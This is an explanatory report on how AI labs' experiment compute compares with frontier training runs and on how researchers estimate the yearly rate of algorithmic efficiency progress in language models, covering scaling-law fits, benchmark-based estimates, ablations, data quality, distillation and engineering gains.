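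Small tests can also lead researchers to reject a good idea. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, like reasoning training, would probably have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2. Researchers could have thought of either method while working with small models, but they needed large ones to find out that it worked.

Large experiments take time as well as chips. If GPT-4.5's final run lasted 90 to 165 days, a team that needed each result to design the next experiment could do only two to four runs of that length a year, however many chips it had.

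### How many full-scale experiments a laboratory can afford

A full-scale experiment is one that uses as much compute as the laboratory's largest training run. The number a laboratory can run each year is its experiment compute divided by the compute of that run. The $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on experiment compute in 2024 would have paid for about 11 more runs like GPT-4.5, so ten is a realistic starting point. If experiment compute then triples each year and the compute of the largest run grows fivefold, the number of full-scale experiments is multiplied by 3/5 each year, a fall of 40%.

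| Year | Experiment compute | Frontier run | Full-scale experiments affordable | Final run as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 3.6 | 22% |
| 3 | 27 | 125 | 2.2 | 32% |
| 4 | 81 | 625 | 1.3 | 44% |

The number of full-scale experiments the laboratory can run halves about every 16 months and falls below one during the fifth year, even though its experiment compute grows 81-fold in the first four years. The laboratory can run more experiments at a tenth or a hundredth of full scale, but their number also falls by 40% a year.

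If experiment compute is lagging behind the frontier run, final runs should take up a growing share of R&D compute, which can be checked. In the last column, that share rises from 9% to 44% in four years. At OpenAI, it seems to have fallen in 2025. R&D spending rose by 80% while GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI could run more experiments at the scale of its newest flagship than before.

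The result depends heavily on how fast the frontier run grows. Threefold annual growth in compute for experiments is close to the estimate for OpenAI, but fivefold growth describes only the very largest runs. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) gives a best guess of 3.5 times a year for the frontier run's future growth. At that rate, the number of possible full-scale experiments would fall by only 14% a year. Part of the reasoning is that fast algorithmic progress makes long runs less attractive, because a run can't use methods that researchers discover after it starts. With efficiency growing threefold a year, methods improve by about 32% in three months. If the frontier run had grown only 1.6 times a year, the upper limit for most state-of-the-art models after GPT-4, the number of possible full-scale experiments would have nearly doubled each year.

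### How far small experiments can stand in for large ones

Even if compute for the frontier training run grows faster than compute for experiments, research need not slow down in proportion, because efficiency gains reduce the compute many experiments need. If the compute needed for a fixed capability, such as GPT-3's, falls by two-thirds each year while experiment compute triples, a laboratory can train nine times as many models of that capability as it could the year before.

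Efficiency gains help with questions that researchers can answer on a model of fixed capability, but they don't increase the number of full-scale experiments researchers can run. The final run uses the improved methods too, and the developer uses the gain to train a more capable model, so a full-scale test still takes as many FLOP as the run it imitates.

Small runs can relieve that shortage only if their results predict those of large runs. For each method, researchers train models at several small sizes, fit a scaling law to the results and extrapolate. Five runs, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from a ten-thousandth to a hundredth of full-scale compute, together use about 1.5% of the compute of one full-scale run. The compute for ten full-scale experiments would be enough for almost 700 such series, and after four years of the squeeze shown in the table, a laboratory could still run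 about 90.

Hoffmann and colleagues successfully chose Chinchilla's size by extrapolating from smaller runs. But careful extrapolation had also produced the earlier, mistaken advice to put most extra compute into model size. Predictions also become less reliable as the gap between the small runs and the large one widens. If a laboratory kept its test runs the same size while the frontier run grew fivefold a year, the ratio between them would grow 625-fold in four years. Extrapolating pretraining loss also wouldn't reveal a method like reasoning training, whose benefit appears in what a large model can do after post-training.

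Choosing better experiments can also save compute. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how much experimental compute AI models need to match the best human expert on eight research tasks. In each task, the model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the expert's score with less than half the compute, a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If that advantage carried over to frontier research, it would offset about a year and a half of the 40% yearly decline.

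Sherburn's result is good evidence that AI can waste fewer small experiments, but it is doubtful that this carries over to much larger training runs. Each attempt had at most 40 H100-hours, about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP at peak speed, which is less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can tell which small results will hold in a run thousands of times larger.

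### OpenAI's experiment counts

Since January 2025, OpenAI has tracked how many experiments its researchers run. The number per active experimenter rose through 2026 and reached a record in August, according to OpenAI's September study. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists experiments among the outputs of research, along with lines of code changed and a capability score.

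A rising count of experiments is weak evidence of faster progress. A short test on a small model counts the same as a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the count could rise while full-scale experiments became rarer. The count rose as use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased, but the company's available compute also grew significantly, and the two effects can't be separated using the count alone. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

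An episode in August 2026 suggests that OpenAI's researchers already had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within days researchers had moved most of the freed chips to other training and experiments. In the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the restriction, while the compute allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of that compute, even though earlier restrictions were already limiting their use.

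## How the rate of algorithmic progress is estimated

Researchers outside the leading laboratories estimate algorithmic progress from records of released models, because they can't see the laboratories' internal tests comparing old and new methods. For each model, they need the training compute, the release date and a measure of capability. Some track how the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability changes over time, while others fit a formula to many models at once.

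### Tracking a fixed level of capability

In the fixed-capability method, an analyst chooses a benchmark score or a pretraining loss and finds the first model that reached it. The analyst then keeps each later model that reached the same level with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of a straight line fitted to these models, on a graph of the logarithm of compute against release date, gives the yearly rate. In an invented example, the least compute needed for a score was 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2024, 3.2 × 10²⁴ a year later and 10²⁴ a year after that. The line falls by half an order of magnitude a year, so algorithmic progress is about 3.2 times a year.

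Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using the pretraining losses of GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Gopher. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, which is a 4.1-fold fall each year. The yearly fall was 3.3-fold for Gopher but only 1.7-fold for Megatron-LM, even though the range of losses that counted as matching Megatron-LM overlapped with the range for GPT-2.

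The choice of level matters partly because some targets are much harder than others to reach with old methods. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* illustrates this with image classifiers. Early models can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so algorithmic progress looks slow, but they might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes progress look very fast. Estimates from the same data can differ about tenfold for this reason.

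In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found an even wider spread. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then applied the fixed-capability method to ten ranges of the scale, each 0.3 units wide. The compute needed fell by a factor of 3 a year for models between 0.9 and 1.2, and by a factor of 400 a year for models between 1.2 and 1.5. The median factor was about 10.

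One of the highest estimates also comes from this method. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Scher then fitted a separate line for each of a series of score levels. The median rate was 16 times a year, and an average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was about 60. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train and scored higher, which implies a rate of about 40 times a year.

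Scher's lines are as unstable as the others. At one score level, the rate was 30,000 times a year. The overall rate was about 200 times a year in early versions of the analysis, before Scher corrected the compute estimates for a couple of models. For the following year, Scher expected a rate of 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

### Fitting a formula to many models

Researchers can avoid choosing a single level by fitting a statistical model to all the data. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that this approach needs a lot of data, which is scarce, and assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

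For their main estimate in 2024, Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla scaling law and added the passage of time:

N_eff = N × exp(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × exp(h(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_effᵃ + B/D_effᵇ

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a base year, and g and h are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Each year, better methods make a model of the same size perform as though it had e^g times as many parameters and e^h times as much training data. Since training compute is about 6ND, this multiplies effective compute by e^(g + h) a year.

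To find g and h, the researchers estimated how fast each penalty in the formula shrank with publication date and divided that rate by the exponent for size. In their preferred fit, the data penalty shrank at a rate of 0.036 a year and its exponent, b, was 0.040, so h was 0.90. The parameter penalty shrank at 0.004 a year and its exponent, a, was 0.068, so g was about 0.06. The sum of g and h is 0.96, which corresponds to growth by a factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6, a year.

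"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fits a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using their test losses on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of English text. Refitting the formula to many random resamples of these models gave a median halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given loss. This means efficiency grew 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year (halving times of 14.3 to 4.5 months). The paper also compares about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit, and the ten best gave a similar median of 7.8 months. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data and got a much wider one, 1.5 to 64 times a year, around the same central estimate.

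The estimate of total progress is more reliable than its division into parameters and data. In the resampled fits, when one growth rate was higher, the other was usually lower, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Long extrapolations are also doubtful. Ho and colleagues calculated that the trend would give a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but nothing in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, which suggests that much of the rest depends on the size of the training run.

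### Using benchmarks instead of loss

Their 2025 study fits a simpler formula to benchmark results, so it captures some of the gains from post-training that pretraining loss leaves out:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share one training recipe, so that only compute varies. Three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability. They then calculated b for every model. Among models that set capability records, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. This implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

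This figure depends heavily on k, as a rough calculation shows. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, so that its natural logarithm rose by 1.5. If k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.30 units of the rise, and the remaining 0.25 units are equivalent to 3.5 times as much compute. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.18 units, and the remaining 0.37 are equivalent to 22 times as much. A low k raises the estimate in two ways: it attributes more of the rise to algorithms, and it makes each unit of capability equivalent to a larger increase in compute.

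These are close to the results from the actual families. Ho and colleagues got 5 times a year with the slope from Llama, 4 times with the slope from Llama 2, and 20 times with the slope from Llama 3.1. The combined uncertainty runs from about 1 to 50 times a year. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, the study would agree fairly well with their earlier estimate of 3 times a year.

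They also tried two ways of using more data. Estimating k from every model with known training compute gave 2.7 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This is probably too low, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods. Fitting compute and release date together gave 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. But compute grew at the same time as methods improved, so a regression can't easily separate their effects.

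*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon tracked by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a tenfold increase in compute raised the time horizon about 2.8-fold. At that rate, compute would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce the whole trend without better methods. If compute actually grew about fourfold a year, better methods had the same effect as a further 3.4-fold increase in compute each year.

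The published estimate is 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. It includes post-training, because METR tests finished models, and time horizon is closer to a measure of useful work than pretraining loss is. But the estimate of how much time horizon rises with compute comes from only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues also had to infer the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores.

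Comparing two models gives a simpler check. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Epoch AI used the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute the older methods would have needed for the same improvement, and got an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Over about five years, the total gain is between 30-fold and 3,000-fold. Unlike the other GPT models in the comparison, gpt-oss-20b uses reasoning training, so the result includes some progress in post-training.

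| Source | Models | Measure and method | Rate per year | Range (95% interval unless noted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss, scaling law | 3 | 1.8–6.3; later 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Benchmarks, slopes from model families | 6 | 1–50 across families |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Benchmarks, regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |
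| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Benchmarks, fixed capability | 10 | 2–400 across levels |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Benchmarks, fixed capability | 16 (median), 60 (weighted mean) | 2–200 (80%, around Scher's forecast of 20) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time horizon, slopes from model families | 3.5 | 1.9–37 |
| Epoch AI | GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | MMLU, fixed compute | 2–5 | None given |

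### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 scaling law assumes that efficiency depends only on publication date, so it treats a university group and OpenAI as having equally good methods if they publish in the same month. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this can badly distort the estimate. Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are, so the effect of better methods gets mixed up with the effect of scale.

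The error can make the estimated rate of progress too low or too high. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the largest datasets, the formula will attribute to extra data some of the improvement that came from better methods, and the estimate will be too low. If a company with excellent methods can lead the market with a modest dataset while a weaker rival needs a huge one, extra data will look nearly useless, and the estimate will be too high.

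Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high. Their fit gives 0.04 for b, the exponent for data, while experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37. Ho and colleagues divide by b to get h, the exponential growth rate of data efficiency, so a first-pass correction would make h about nine times smaller, reducing it from 0.90 to about 0.10. Data efficiency would then improve by a factor of 1.1 a year instead of 2.5, and most of the measured progress would disappear.

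Whitfill also ran simulations with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The standard fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's dataset size and the quality of its methods was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much the simulated laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Selection may explain the low value of b, but Ho and colleagues attribute it to the size of the models in their data, most of which used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Over much of that range, scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on both studies, nevertheless wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026 that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

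It weakens the 2024 formula more than it weakens the claim that progress is fast. If efficiency grew 1.1 times a year, it would improve only 1.6-fold in five years, while the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b implies at least a 30-fold gain. The studies that measure the effect of compute within one model family also avoid part of the problem, because one laboratory trained every model in the family with the same methods. But they must assume that compute helps other laboratories' models as much as it helps Meta's or Alibaba's. Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign the methods or the compute themselves.

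### Unknown compute and unreliable benchmarks

Differences in efficiency between laboratories can also distort estimates from the fixed-capability method. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would show efficiency improving by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, a year, but OpenAI was probably already more efficient than xAI.

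A case like this has a large influence because so few models have known training compute. Ho and colleagues fitted some of their lines to as few as three models. Errors in outside estimates of compute also bias the line. The analyst always keeps the model that seems to have used the least compute, so an estimate that is too low is more likely to end up on the line than one that is too high.

Post-training causes a further mismatch, because benchmark scores include its benefits while the compute figures mostly cover pretraining. If a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and another 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, an analyst who counts only the pretraining will think the model is twice as efficient as it is. The error was small when post-training used about 1% of the compute, but it grows with that share. There is too little public data to estimate a separate trend for post-training. Epoch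 AI notes that Anthropic has informally put it at 3 times a year but gave no reasoning.

Within months or a few years of a benchmark's release, the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is better. Ho and colleagues combined many benchmarks to track progress over a longer period. But developers may train specifically for well-known tests, which would make later models look more capable than they are in ordinary use.

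Ho and colleagues checked for training for the test by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers report results with benchmarks on which they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to two to three months of progress at the frontier, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The comparison used only 19 benchmarks, so it can't rule out a moderate effect. Still, training for the test probably explains only a small part of a rate like 10 or 20 times a year.

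### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Catch-up progress shows how soon a competitor with less compute can match an existing model. Frontier progress is how much improved methods add to what the leading developers can do with their largest training runs. To measure frontier progress, researchers would need to know how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best model. Nobody uses the old methods to train a model that good, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller models.

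Catch-up is often faster, and distillation is only one reason. Followers also know that the capability is achievable, and they may be catching up with a model that used far more compute than it needed. Scher's figures of 16 and 60 are explicitly for catch-up. The estimate of 6 from model families is closer to a frontier rate, since it follows record-setting models and leaves out distilled ones. Including distilled models changed it only slightly, to 5. That suggests distillation doesn't account for most of the gap between these figures, although laboratories often don't say which models they distilled.

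The roughly tenfold saving in pretraining compute from reasoning methods probably explains more of the gap, because it came in the middle of the period Scher studied. Spread over two and a half years, a one-time tenfold saving would add a factor of about 2.5 a year, raising a pretraining rate of 3 to about 7.5. But several of Scher's lines cover less than a year, and if the whole saving fell within one year, the rate would be 30. Scher's median of 16 is between these figures, which is consistent with steady pretraining progress of about 3 times a year plus one large advance in post-training. In that case, the median would be a poor guide to later years unless advances of that size kept coming.

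### Cheaper answers are a separate measure

Algorithmic progress in training is also different from the falling price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers caused part of the fall. The price still fell about 3-fold a year when they looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices.

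That figure is close to the 3 times a year for training, but Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists the two figures together with a guess of about 4 times a year that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in 2025. The corresponding halving times are 8, 7.5 and 6 months. The costs of training and running models can move in opposite directions. Training a small model on extra data, for example, costs more but makes each answer cheaper. A reasoning model can need much less training compute for a given score but writes many more tokens for each answer. Scher's method counts the saving in training but not the cost of the extra tokens.

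In his 2026 newsletter, Anson Ho's best guess is that the algorithmic efficiency of all training, including post-training, grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Multiplying a threefold yearly gain in pretraining by Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold for post-training gives a similar figure, 9, but this is weak support because the post-training estimate has no published reasoning behind it. The lower part of Ho's interval has better evidence than the upper part, because the highest estimates come mainly from catch-up and from trend lines fitted to a handful of models. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows 8-fold a year with a twofold efficiency gain and 40-fold with a tenfold gain.

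## Where the efficiency gains come from

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has a similar design to GPT-2, from February 2019. Both are Transformers, networks in which each token draws directly on the tokens before it. DeepSeek-V3 adds mixture of experts and newer versions of several components. If algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and Epoch AI's Anson Ho finds it hard to see how such changes could explain a gain that large.

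Some of the efficiency gains may come from methods that save more compute as training runs grow, and some may come from better data. Analysts may also be counting engineering work that makes larger runs possible as if it reduced the FLOP a model needs.

### Improvements to the model, one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured individual improvements with ablation experiments. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

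| Newer method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| The SwiGLU function instead of GeLU inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Less than 1.05 |

Even these modest gains overstate the total. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that a model with four components reverted at once would need 3.55 times as much compute, but when the researchers tested this, it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Reverting one component at a time therefore measures how poorly the old component fits the newer model, as well as how outdated it is.

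The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language models before 2017. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better tokenizers brings the total gain to about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' trend.

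### Gains that grow with the size of the run

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and has to fit everything it remembers into a memory of fixed size. This limits how much it can learn from long passages, so a larger training run helps it less. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the same kind of curve to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

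Here 1.9 is the study's value for E, the loss of an ideal predictor, and A and α are fitted numbers. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Its advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. An earlier version of the study found similar advantages of 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. With the fitted exponents, the advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

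The gain from switching from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the Chinchilla formula that the switch makes training about 1.2 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 times at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, which is unclear for many models.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, replacing LSTMs with Transformers improves efficiency 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else, including mixture of experts, 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two innovations account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times larger, and better data, better tokenizers or many small innovations might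 explain the difference.

The main weakness is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the true difference between the exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* reports that the earlier version gave a total of more than 20,000 and attributed 91% of the gain to the same two innovations. That version extrapolated further, to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, but this explains only part of the difference, since the revised curves would give roughly 8,000 at that scale. Researchers have also spent much less effort learning to scale LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap.

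Experiments with mixture of experts support scale dependence without such a long extrapolation. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that the design's advantage over ordinary "dense" models grew steadily with compute. To test their prediction of a more than sevenfold saving at 10²² FLOP, they trained two models on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model, which used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, matched a dense model with 6.1 billion. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture of experts, so they probably understated both its value and the role of scale.

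Other gains shrink as models get larger. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The fastest were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient for models with 1.2 billion.

Scale dependence only partly explains the puzzle about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In Gundlach and colleagues' account, the largest efficiency gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so that switch can't explain any gain between the two models.

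### Better data

The argument that better data drives efficiency gains came before good measurements of its effect. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed most of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Laboratories were also paying experts to write examples, and two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

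Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed an experiment that would train old and new model designs on both old and new data, with the same compute. Patel and Han ran something close to this experiment in 2026. They chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a trained classifier.

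Patel and Han compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss on any one body of text would have favoured models trained on similar text. Their gains of 12.0-fold from data and 3.7-fold from recipes are for runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two kinds of improvement worked almost independently, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

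Together, data and recipes give a 44-fold gain, or about 1.9 times a year. Data accounts for 1.5 times a year and recipes for 1.24. The total is well below most published estimates for larger models, as one would expect if some methods save more at larger scales. The gain is at fixed compute, so growing training runs can't explain it.

Gains from better data might be smaller for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when developers remove poor text, but a large one can learn from almost everything. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this with five filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of a 670-million-token sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was limited, but it beat all five filtered versions once models had at least 330 million parameters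 and had trained for long enough, with many passes over the data. Large models even learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection could beat training on a standard filtered version once training compute reaches about 10³⁰ FLOP, 50,000 times what GPT-4 used. If compute grows 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-4's level, it would reach that point between late 2029 and early 2031, so filtering can still help for some years. Developers who train small models on far more than the optimal amount of data may reach that point sooner, because they have to repeat a heavily filtered dataset dozens of times.

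Multiplying these measurements gives a rough estimate of the total efficiency gain from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. At 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 used, the Chinchilla correction contributes a factor of about 18. Mixture of experts contributes at least 7 if Tian and colleagues' result holds at that size, and data contributes 12 if Patel and Han's does. Other changes to the model contribute between 1.3 and 3.7. The total gain is therefore between 2,000 and 5,600 times, or about 4 times a year. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but growth of 10 times a year over the whole period would require a total more than a hundred times larger. Ho's guess of 10 times a year includes post-training and covers only recent years, and he thinks progress may have sped up.

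### Synthetic data and distillation

Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, which AI labs now use widely. Much of it comes from distillation, in which a larger "teacher" model is used to train a smaller "student". The apparent savings in compute can be very large. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took only 3% as much compute to train.

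That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, and a developer starting without one would have needed 103%. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied when distillation saves compute, using models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. It beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a teacher has to be trained for a single student, ordinary training is the better choice. Even with a teacher available, distillation's advantage holds only up to a compute budget that rises with the size of the student. With enough data or compute, ordinary training does equally well.

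How much compute is overlooked per student depends on how many students share the teacher. In an invented example, training the teacher takes 10²⁶ FLOP, training a student takes 10²⁵, and ordinary training would need 5 × 10²⁵ to match the student. Training the student looks 5 times as efficient as ordinary training if we ignore the teacher. If we include the teacher, one student takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice as much as ordinary training. With ten students, the total falls to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, which is 2.5 times as efficient as ordinary training.

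Distillation is a one-time invention, but its benefits can keep growing as teachers improve. Better teachers often require larger training runs, so small models may need less compute partly because large ones are using more. But Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher can become so much better than its student that the student learns less from it.

### Engineering that makes larger runs possible

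Some of the most valuable research hardly lowers the FLOP needed for a given loss. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge argues that the main purpose of research on model design is to remove obstacles to larger runs. One example is QK norm, which rescales numbers inside the attention mechanism. It barely changes the loss of a small model, but without it those numbers can grow until training a large model becomes unstable. Another is grouped-query attention, which cuts the stored data a model must read for each new token. This helped extend the text a model can handle at once from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands.

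A small ablation would give QK norm an efficiency gain of about 1, meaning no improvement. In a run large enough to fail without QK norm, the gain has no finite value, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the result. Patel and Han similarly say that their 3.7-fold gain from recipes understates the value of work on models, since much of that work made larger amounts of compute usable.

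Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, sorts progress into five categories to keep such work separate from savings in FLOP:

- Improvements to the core learning method. Byrnes guesses that these have added at most about tenfold since 2018, beyond the Transformer itself.
- Methods that make long texts practical, whose value Byrnes can't quantify.
- Optimisations for particular hardware, such as faster code and lower-precision arithmetic.
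- Better data, including distillation.
- Changes that efficiency doesn't describe well, such as reasoning, tool use and the ability to handle images.

Hardware optimisations have a ceiling, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. They also have to be redone as clusters grow. A commenter on Byrnes's post lists utilisation of 30% for a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, and 39% for Meta's Llama 4 on 32,000 chips in 2025. Engineers had to do a lot of work to keep utilisation roughly level.

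Treating this work as algorithmic progress can count the same gain twice. If a company doubles its chips, utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. The company now does twice as much computing, which the compute estimate already includes. Also counting the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would make the doubling look like a tripling. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's estimate of a 4-fold gain each year includes gains of this kind, since Amodei explicitly counts ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware. Byrnes has never trained a language model and offers this as a guess.

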